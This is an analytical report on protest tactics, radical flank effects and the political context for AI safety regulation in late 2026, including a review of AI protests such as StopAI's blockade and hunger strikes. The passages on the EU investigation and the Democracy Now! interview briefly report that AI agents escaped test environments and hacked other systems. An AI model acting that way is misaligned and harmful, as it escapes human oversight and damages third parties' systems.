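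In the climate experiment, support for the moderate group averaged 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it did not, a gain of about a seventh of a standard deviation. The gain in the animal rights experiment was about the same. The group using radical tactics lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, its support fell by about half a standard deviation. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates, so a group that demands more without using radical tactics probably won't make moderate groups look more reasonable.

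There are reasons to expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast easy to see. Opponents can also try to convince the public that the groups are one organisation, which Simpson and colleagues think could weaken or reverse the effect. And because the experiments compared moderates alongside a radical group with moderates alongside a peaceful one, they can't show whether the moderates would have been better off alone.

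Evidence from real protests is mixed. Social Change Lab, which researches protest, surveyed 1,415 people about Just Stop Oil's disruption of the M25 motorway around London. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil increased support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation. Berglund and colleagues think surveys of this kind provide very slight support for such an effect.

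*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation rose, news articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future, the moderate school-strike movement. Comments on left-leaning news sites also became more favourable to Fridays for Future, but comments on right-leaning sites became more hostile. These effects did not persist over longer periods.

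People who comment on news sites are not representative of the electorate. But if voters split the same way, a radical flank would help least under a right-wing government, because the voters that government's officials most need to keep would be the ones turning against the moderates.

### What violence cost in 1968

A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radicals can either help or harm a movement's moderates, which is known as a radical flank effect. It concluded that harm was more likely when the radicals used violence. The best evidence on how violence affects votes comes from Omar Wasow's 2020 study of black-led protest in the United States.

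Wasow compared how counties voted in the 1964, 1968 and 1972 presidential elections with and without a protest within 100 miles in the previous two years. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Nearby protest where protesters used violence lowered it by between 2.2 and 5.4 points.

Violence might have broken out in places that were already turning against the Democrats, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate its effect on the vote. He studied the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Rain keeps people off the streets, and a wet week in April is unlikely to affect a November election in any other way. Wasow used rainfall to predict where violence occurred, and estimated that the violence reduced the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage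 points in heavily white counties. Rainfall before the assassination, or after most of the unrest was over, had no such relationship with the vote. The Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of 10,000 simulated elections without the April violence.

Wasow's explanation centres on news coverage. Reporters tended to write about civil rights when police attacked peaceful protesters, and about disorder when protesters were violent. Between December 1962 and the middle of 1963, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 48%. By August 1967, about 41% named crime, riots or similar concerns about order.

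The figures may not carry over to other periods. Ryan Enos, another political scientist, points out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial tension in the 1960s was close to its peak for the century and that the decade's riots were far more destructive than recent unrest. His own research on violent protest in Los Angeles found that it moved voters in a liberal direction on some education measures. Still, most of the evidence suggests that violence won't help a movement, and the 1.6-point gain that Wasow found was for nonviolent protest, so it doesn't support the use of vandalism or blockades.

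### Repression and refusal

A government can punish protesters more easily if the public already dislikes them. Conservative ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher protest laws, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of the group's activists to between four and five years in prison. Demand for such laws already existed before the group became known, when 63% of respondents in a poll supported a bill that would criminalise tactics such as blocking roads.

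Just Stop Oil's tactics may, however, have made severe punishment easier to defend. When Berglund and colleagues asked in 2023 about nonviolent but disruptive protest in general, 29% of people favoured prison sentences. In a 2024 survey, a majority welcomed the sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but Berglund and colleagues accept that the group may have been somewhat counterproductive in this respect. The laws also bind other movements, including ones that had no say in Just Stop Oil's tactics.

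Repression can win protesters sympathy, as it did when police attacked civil rights marchers in front of cameras. This is less likely when protesters can't get their own account into the news. Berglund and colleagues found that most of the articles they sampled from April 2022 quoted Just Stop Oil activists, but only about half as many did by June 2023. By then, reporters more often quoted politicians, affected businesses and annoyed members of the public.

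There is less evidence on officials who refuse demands to avoid looking coerced, partly because few would admit it. The sociologist Fabio Rojas found a similar effect in black-led protests at American universities, where greater disruption made it harder for sympathetic administrators to support the protesters' demands. Labour's leaders faced a similar problem with Just Stop Oil. They already planned to ban new oil and gas licences, as the group wanted, yet Keir Starmer and Rachel Reeves both called the group "pathetic". Labour kept the ban once in office. Politicians may need to insult a group in public before they can safely do what it asks, so a movement shouldn't judge its influence by how officials talk about it.

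### Threatening officials while persuading the public

Protest against the Vietnam War had only marginal influence on policy. According to Amenta and colleagues, Doug McAdam and Yang Su argued in 2002 that this was because the movement could not threaten elites and persuade the public at the same time. A large, orderly march may win over people watching at home but gives officials little to fear. Disorder worries officials more and tends to drive those people away.

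A movement can try to have one organisation make threats while another persuades. The flank experiments suggest that this can work, but the gains are small and depend on the public continuing to see the two organisations as separate.

Electoral pressure avoids some of the difficulty, because a campaign to unseat a politician need not disrupt people's daily lives, but it can still set a movement back in other ways. Amenta's 2022 study, *Social Movements and “Social Security”*, examined six episodes in the 1930s and 1940s in which the old-age pension movement had broad influence over legislation. In some of these episodes, but not all, the movement also influenced the ideas written into the laws, such as who deserved a pension and why, or how the national press explained the laws after they passed, and sometimes its actions backfired.

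The study's explanation is that shaping ideas takes a favourable context and different abilities from those needed to win votes. Legislators who fear a movement may vote for larger payments without accepting its reasons for them. This matters later because the ideas in a law affect which groups form around it and what they can plausibly ask for next.

### When unpopular tactics still work

Kevin Young, who also developed the argument about pressure on companies, thinks that movements worry too much about public approval. In an article that UMass Amherst summarises, Young and Thomas-Walters argue that the 1963 Birmingham protests succeeded because they cost shops money, even though public opinion was not on the demonstrators' side. They conclude that climate activists should impose "sustained and escalating costs" on powerful institutions, such as the banks that fund fossil fuels.

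In the rule's terms, p × s was large for a Birmingham merchant. Some white customers might resent a concession, but the harm from that was smaller, so he had reason to concede even if he didn't like the protesters or think anyone else did.

Waging Nonviolence (2022) defends radical tactics more cautiously, arguing that people should judge them by their effect on support for policies and willingness to join the movement, not by whether the public likes the protest. It makes an exception for tactics close to violence, which more often lose public support.

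Young and Thomas-Walters are right about Birmingham, but their argument fails when the disruption hurts people other than the target, as when protesters block a motorway. It also fails when the target answers to the people the protest annoys. Birmingham's merchants wanted the protests to stop, but a politician may gain votes by condemning protests and so prefer that they continue. Just Stop Oil gave Conservative ministers that kind of opportunity.

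The authorities can also end some kinds of pressure quickly, such as a road blockade, but they can't force boycotters to buy. In Streyczek's data, the median Last Generation protest had about ten participants, and police can remove that many people from a road in a few hours.

Finally, a movement may need something that the target it has frightened can't deliver. Birmingham's merchants could desegregate their own lunch counters, but only Congress could pass the Civil Rights Act, and its members had to consider what their voters thought. A movement that uses unpopular tactics to win concessions from companies may therefore struggle to win a majority when it later needs one.

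### Which assertive tactics carry the least risk?

The safest assertive tactics are probably those in which supporters lawfully withhold something of their own from the person or company making the decision. They can refuse to vote or volunteer for a politician, or to buy from a company. Bystanders lose little, and the government has little excuse to arrest anyone. This ranking rests mainly on reasoning about who would be harmed, because the experiments described here tested blockades, vandalism and violence, not boycotts or campaigns to unseat politicians.

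Stronger pressure can also lead opponents to organise. An electoral threat is public, so a wealthy industry can promise to protect any politician who resists it. A movement should expect this and choose contests where volunteers and local reputation matter more than advertising. It should also avoid targeting politicians who support it, which the Congressional Union failed to do.

Strikes are riskier than boycotts because they often interrupt services that other people rely on, and the strikes of 1946–47 ended with a law that restricted unions. The more promising disruptive protests are nonviolent and aimed at a body that can grant the demand itself, like ACT UP's protest against the Food and Drug Administration. Nylund's results suggest that choosing a deserving target won't make the public like the protesters more. Choosing carefully still matters because the disruption then falls on the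 target rather than on strangers.

Movements can also make it easier for officials to give way without seeming to. A promise of help at the next election looks less like coercion than a threat does. When a threat is necessary, it may be most effective before anyone carries it out, as A. Philip Randolph's threat to march on Washington was in 1941.

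## How unfavourable is the political context for AI safety in late 2026?

More officials in Washington are willing to act on AI safety than at the end of 2025. Advocates often plan on the assumption that few are, which was fairly accurate then but is now out of date. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced a leading company to withdraw its best models, and by December members of both parties had proposed bills to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Yet no federal law requires developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, and the White House still prefers voluntary agreements.

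How unfavourable the political context is therefore varies by venue. The table shows who decides in each venue, whether an agency could act, and who could stop a new binding rule. Industry opposition and public opinion also matter, but they affect all the American venues.

| Venue | Who decides, and what they want | Agency able to act | Who could block a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive | President Trump, who wants a lead over China and protection from AI-enabled hacking | The Commerce Department can restrict exports, but its AI testing centre is tiny | The president himself, and courts if he lacks legal authority |
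| US Congress | Republicans until January 2027, then Democrats, who sponsor most of the strongest bills | None with power over releases until a law creates one | 41 senators, or the president |
| California and New York | State lawmakers who have already passed frontier AI laws | State offices that receive safety reports | The governor, or Congress by overriding state law |
| European Union | The European Commission, which has a law to enforce and an economy to protect | Yes, with power to fine companies and restrict models | Member states or the European Parliament |
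| United Kingdom | A Labour government that wants AI investment | A respected testing institute without power to block a release | Mainly the government itself |

### A White House that intervenes but doesn't want rules

Trump returned to office in 2025 opposed to AI regulation and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trump's officials spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI and dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Their attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026.

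The change was hesitant. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the draft order, and told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June. The order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for a cybersecurity review, up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Council on Foreign Relations called it a shift towards federal oversight, but the review is voluntary and concerns hacking, only one of the dangers that worry AI safety advocates.

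Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, Anthropic's other leading model, and the public lost access to both until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it.

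The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis for the liberal think tank, repeated the argument in Lawfare in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Critics outside the left have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy institute, had already called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

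What happened in June and July can fairly be called "licensing", but the word suggests more of a system than exists. Companies can ordinarily read a licence's rules, apply and appeal, but nobody outside the government and its partners can read these rules. The evidence consists of one forced withdrawal and one request that OpenAI accepted. The legal basis is also weak. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not impose mandatory licensing unless an existing statute supported it or Congress passed a new one. Officials used export controls, perhaps because they already had that power, but Congress did not design those controls for judging whether a model is safe for domestic use.

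The administration's motives also matter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were less alarmed by the model than angry with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to the military use of Claude. The Center for American Progress describes the same feud but says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If Transformer is right, the episode is weak evidence of how Trump would treat a dangerous model from a company he likes.

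In late September, Trump signed a second executive order and an accord on "super intelligence" with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

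The accord had no deadlines until December. Each company has now agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract with one by 31 December.

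The administration also lacks a strong agency to check on the companies. Its AI testing centre sits in the Commerce Department, and officials have renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its director resigned in July after three months. The head of the federal standards institute was to fill in (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

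The federal AI security centre is too small and too dependent on the White House to be relied on to keep working on AI safety if elected officials lose interest. In June, a House committee approved a measure that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). This would make it harder for a president to close the centre.

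### Congress after January

Until recently, the main obstacle in Congress was getting a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy was preparing an AI "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators said none of these proposals was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

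Party leaders were part of the problem. Lawmakers who wanted to act on AI also could not agree on what to do, according to *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026). The Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, shows how hard it was to compromise. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it.

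Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The new majority will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major frontier AI proposals that were pending by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

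| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan, Democrat | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff, Democrat | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats, and Maloy, Republican | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties | Government evaluators inside the companies |

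The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of AI development. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

None of the three is law, and any that has not passed before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next. Starting again would do little harm, since the new majority is friendlier to the sponsors. The Senate's rules are a bigger obstacle. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can stop a bill that a majority supports. Budget bills need only a simple majority, but Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget, so a licensing system would probably not qualify.

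Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators when all of them vote. With 53 senators, as Republicans have had since 2025, a majority party whose senators all support a bill needs seven votes from the other party if the president will sign it and 14 if he won't. Trump's position therefore doubles the number of votes needed from the other party in the Senate, and the bill also needs a two-thirds majority in the House.

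Trump has reasons to sign a bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as effectively a formal version of the administration's current approach. A statute would give him clear authority over model releases, where he now relies on export controls and companies' cooperation. But a law could also constrain him. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Trump has kept his own framework secret, so he would presumably dislike all of these.

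His allies could also ask for an override of state laws in return for his signature. The June draft contained an override, which divided people who otherwise wanted a federal law. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but that the override did enough damage to make the whole bill harmful as written. Supporters might instead attach a bill to legislation the president needs, such as the annual defence authorisation, so that he would have more to lose from a veto.

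Timing is a further problem for the SAFE AI Act. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after signing. If Trump signed it in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, the month he is due to leave office, so his successor would decide how seriously to enforce them.

The new majority can refuse to pass an override of state law, hold committee hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. Congress is therefore about to become a favourable venue for a movement defending existing state rules, while one that needs a new statute will find it more open than before but still blocked. Hearings also don't always help advocates' cause. Members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive in early December, but the issue was whether the company's chips had reached China.

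### States that have already acted

Some American officials are willing to pass frontier AI laws, as California and New York have shown. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state (usually within 15 days), and protect whistleblowers. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

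Neither law lets officials stop a company from releasing a model, and a $3 million fine means little to a company that spends billions on computing. But both laws require companies to write down their safety commitments where regulators and journalists can check them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state laws.

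States can regulate AI without federal permission, but Congress can override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after advocates and many state officials fought it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he still needs judges to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

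The proposed override in the Great American AI Act was narrower. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says it would have lasted three years and applied to state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would still have covered the states' frontier AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a bill in July, which covered independent audits and transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By December Trahan had revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. None of the three proposals included an override, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable". The danger to the state laws has receded, though an override could return as part of a deal with Trump.

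### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union already has the binding law and enforcement agency that American advocates are asking for. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in global turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's maximum.

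Advocates in Europe therefore need the Commission to use its existing powers more than they need new ones. An early test could come soon, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission will have much less power over what companies do with a model before selling it, when some of the most serious accidents could happen. Europe also wants AI investment and good trade relations with the United States, either of which could make officials cautious.

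In the United Kingdom, Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, then put off its bill in 2025. The government's AI Security Institute has technical staff whom other countries envy, but it tests models with the companies' cooperation and can't block a release. A British government with a secure majority faces few veto points and can usually pass the laws it wants, so the delay suggests that this one cares more about growth and its relationship with Washington than about keeping its promise.

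China regulates AI more heavily than the United States. Since 2023, it has required companies offering generative AI to the public to follow rules on security assessment and registration that strongly emphasise political content. The state could quickly limit frontier development if its leaders wanted to. But independent groups can't campaign freely or threaten officials with defeat at an election, so almost none of political mediation theory's strategies for an unfavourable context are available to them. Foreign advocates are largely limited to scientific exchange and diplomacy.

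### Support is wide, but is it strong?

Americans favour limits on AI by large margins. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% wanted AI developed as fast as possible with fewer rules. The question combined safety with data security, so some of the 80% may have been thinking about their privacy. Hashim and colleagues report that voters in a December 2026 poll for Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. That is closer to what AI safety advocates want than the rules Gallup asked about.

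These polls don't show how many people would change their vote over AI. The Nuclear Freeze had wide support, but most members of Congress had little reason to fear losing votes over it, and the midterms suggest that the same is true of AI. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

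AI matters more to voters than it used to, but often for reasons other than catastrophic risk. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, found candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The Center for American Progress sees public distrust of AI turning into anger at data centres, and doubts that rules for frontier models alone will calm it. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by opposing a local data centre, without doing anything about the models companies train in existing ones.

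Politicians still seem to expect AI to affect future elections. In December, Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028, and Trahan urged Democrats to act before then. Officials who expect to lose votes over AI may act before polls show that they would.

The organised opposition is rich but divided. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on AI in the 2028 campaign to far exceed the midterm total, and some of that will come from companies that want as little regulation as possible. Other companies want some rules, or at least a say in them. OpenAI's leaders called in December for standards to keep people in control of AI, and all six signatories of the accord accepted outside audits. Companies may support mild requirements partly to avoid stricter ones or to replace a patchwork of state laws. An audit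 requirement is therefore likely to meet less resistance than a limit on how fast capabilities can grow.

### Who is unwilling to do what?

The Trump administration opposes general, binding rules but will control particular models when it chooses. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this combination a "shadow AI policy". Trump went further than any previous president in using the powers he holds alone when he forced a company to withdraw a model. But he has used the same freedom to keep the rules secret and make the main safety commitments voluntary.

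The sponsors of the federal bills are sympathetic and have demanded votes, but leaders have kept the bills off the floor. Some of the sponsors' colleagues may be indifferent, and others may want a law but disagree about which one. It is hard to tell these two groups apart while nobody has to vote. After January, Democratic leaders will no longer be able to blame a Republican majority for the lack of votes, so their choices will show how much they care.

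The premise that few officials will act is most accurate for the most ambitious demands. California already requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, and six companies have promised the White House that they will undergo outside audits. Several members of Congress support giving the government power to block a release. Far fewer have backed a limit on the pace of development, and only Sanders's proposal would ban superintelligence. The same senator may therefore support a campaign for audits and oppose one for a halt.

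## What have marches, hunger strikes and blockades over AI achieved?

Many people who protest over AI want a pause or a ban, the demands that the fewest officials support. Their protests have attracted some national news coverage, and the largest recent march drew about a thousand people. There is little sign so far that a march, hunger strike or blockade has changed a decision by a company or an official.

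### Who protests, and for what

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to halt what it calls "dangerous frontier AI" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter that March inspired the name. A separate organisation, PauseAI US, keeps strictly to the law. It rejects signs that could suggest violence, such as pictures of blood, and assigns a volunteer to keep protesters from blocking the pavement.

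StopAI began in 2024 because Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to break the law and PauseAI would not allow it. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman, "I kicked them out." StopAI demands a permanent global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at every task.

Stop the AI Race, whose organisers include Michaël Trazzi, asks for much less. It wants the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same. The precision of this demand attracted at least one marcher, Robin Sloan, who writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would not have joined a march against AI in general.

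The conditional pledge is also far easier to concede than StopAI's ban. A chief executive can make it while expecting rivals to refuse, and if they do, the company carries on as before. The pledge could still help a government trying to negotiate a pause, because the government would know which companies had already agreed in principle.

Newer coalitions bring in people with other complaints about AI. In August 2026, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable, which wants a freeze on AI development while Congress writes rules. In Britain, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for regulation and democratic oversight, and lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres among its reasons.

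### Blocking OpenAI's doors

StopAI's members blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters several times between October 2024 and February 2025. The blockade that led to a trial took place on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, protesters chained and locked the front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday, so the blockade probably kept few people from work.

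Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, was the first StopAI member to stand trial in the city. She hoped to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a worse harm, and to call OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a witness. A member of StopAI's defence team made national headlines in November 2025 by serving Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage, but the court quashed it the next month. On the morning Kaufmyn was due in court, about 20 members held a press conference at City Hall. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that no other outlet answered the emailed press release.

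The jury convicted Kaufmyn of trespassing and interfering with a business, among other charges, and she went to jail on 14 August 2026, aged 69. She is probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) gives her sentence as seven days, but Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* says two weeks.

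Going to jail won her a national audience. In a short statement that Democracy Now! recorded from the jail, she warned that AI might kill everyone, but she also blamed it for surveillance, job losses, suicides and deaths in Gaza. A listener could easily have missed that StopAI wants a ban on superintelligence.

The programme then interviewed Connor Leahy of ControlAI, an advocacy group that briefs lawmakers. Leahy had time to explain superintelligence and argue that governments should criminalise building it. This may have been a small radical flank effect, in which one activist's imprisonment led to airtime for a more conventional group. But a few weeks earlier, AI agents had broken out of OpenAI's systems and attacked another company, so the programme might have invited Leahy anyway.

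The clearest official response to the blockade was hostile and came from Brooke Jenkins, the city's elected district attorney, who praised the jury for rejecting "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". The protesters had not threatened anything Jenkins valued, and prosecuting them probably helped her look firm on crime.

The blockades also had serious consequences for StopAI. Kaufmyn's jail term came eighteen months after her protest. In December 2025 police booked Reichstadter into jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. He argued that the blockades had won worldwide attention, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Yet Gazetteer SF found in 2026 that StopAI was struggling to gain support even in San Francisco.

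### Two hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could cause human extinction and call for an end to its development. After 30 days Amodei had not replied, and Reichstadter ended the hunger strike because, as he told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down".

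That same month Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office. He asked DeepMind to say it would pause if the other leading companies did, which later became the demand of Stop the AI Race. He ended his fast sooner than Reichstadter, without getting the commitment.

A hunger strike puts most pressure on whoever is responsible for keeping the striker alive. When imprisoned suffragists refused food in 1917, the authorities had to choose between force-feeding them and letting them die. Anthropic did not have custody of Reichstadter, so it could wait. It risked some bad publicity, and employees who walked past him might have felt uncomfortable, but neither was enough to get him a meeting.

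The strikers kept organising. Trazzi helped run a march through San Francisco in March 2026, and Futurism reports that Reichstadter took part. Fasting may have made them better known to other activists, though people willing to go without food for a cause would probably have found another way to campaign.

### From company offices to Downing Street

In March 2026, protesters marched from Anthropic's headquarters to OpenAI's and xAI's, in what Trazzi called the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Stop the AI Race marched again on 11 July, from OpenAI to Anthropic.

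Protesters in Washington linked the companies to politicians more directly. On 10 August, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they carried signs such as "OpenAI bought my senator" and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them. The organisers, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT, described the sit-in as one of many actions across more than 20 states that month urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

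The autumn rallies in San Francisco were small. About two dozen people joined a Stop the AI Race rally outside Dreamforce, a technology conference, on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October, Irreplaceable held a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses to demand an AI freeze and federal rules. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. If every site had drawn as many, the national total would have been about 1,200.

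The London protests were larger. On 21 November about 1,000 people marched from the BBC to Downing Street to demand a pause and international rules, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives the same figure and adds that PauseAI called the rally its largest yet. On 5 December hundreds of people took the same route with Pull The Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They wanted government controls on AI and on the growth of data centres, and police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon. Both turnout figures come from minor outlets, so they are approximate. The December coalition had a wider set of complaints but does not seem to have drawn a larger crowd, though two marches are too few to show why.

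Future Humanism quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, on why a march might aim at politicians: "I don't think that the pressure on companies will ever work." He thinks companies are built not to care about the problem. Many of the American protests have still taken place outside company offices.

### What the targets stood to lose

| Action | Target | Demand | What refusing could cost the target |
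|---|---|---|---|
| StopAI blockade, February 2025 | OpenAI | Stop building superintelligence | A locked door on a Saturday |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Call for an end to development, or pledge to pause if others do | Bad publicity |
| Stop the AI Race marches, March and July 2026 | AI companies | Pledge to pause if others do | Bad publicity and perhaps unease among staff |
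| Washington sit-in, August 2026 | OpenAI's lobbyists and the politicians they deal with | Politicians to "Dump Big Tech" | Embarrassment about ties to the industry |
| Irreplaceable walkout, October 2026 | Congress | A freeze and federal rules | Very little |
| London marches, November and December 2026 | British government | A pause, or tighter controls | Very little, unless marchers can sway votes |

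None of these actions clearly threatened an official's position. In terms of political mediation theory, the blockade and the sit-in were disruptive but not very assertive, and the marches exerted limited pressure. The theory predicts that such actions will fail to move hostile officials, so if these did fail, that doesn't show that assertive action would have failed too.

The sit-in came closest to affecting something politicians value, because a senator who appears to be controlled by a company can lose votes. But it accused politicians in general, which gave no particular senator a reason to return a donation or change a vote. The October walkout had a similar weakness because it addressed its demand to Congress as a whole, even though it took place two weeks before the midterm elections, when members had most reason to listen.

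Pressuring an official who answers to local voters won't work if that official can't deliver what the protesters want. *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* announced a march asking San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. Even if the mayor and board had the legal power to do this, companies could move researchers and train models in data centres elsewhere.

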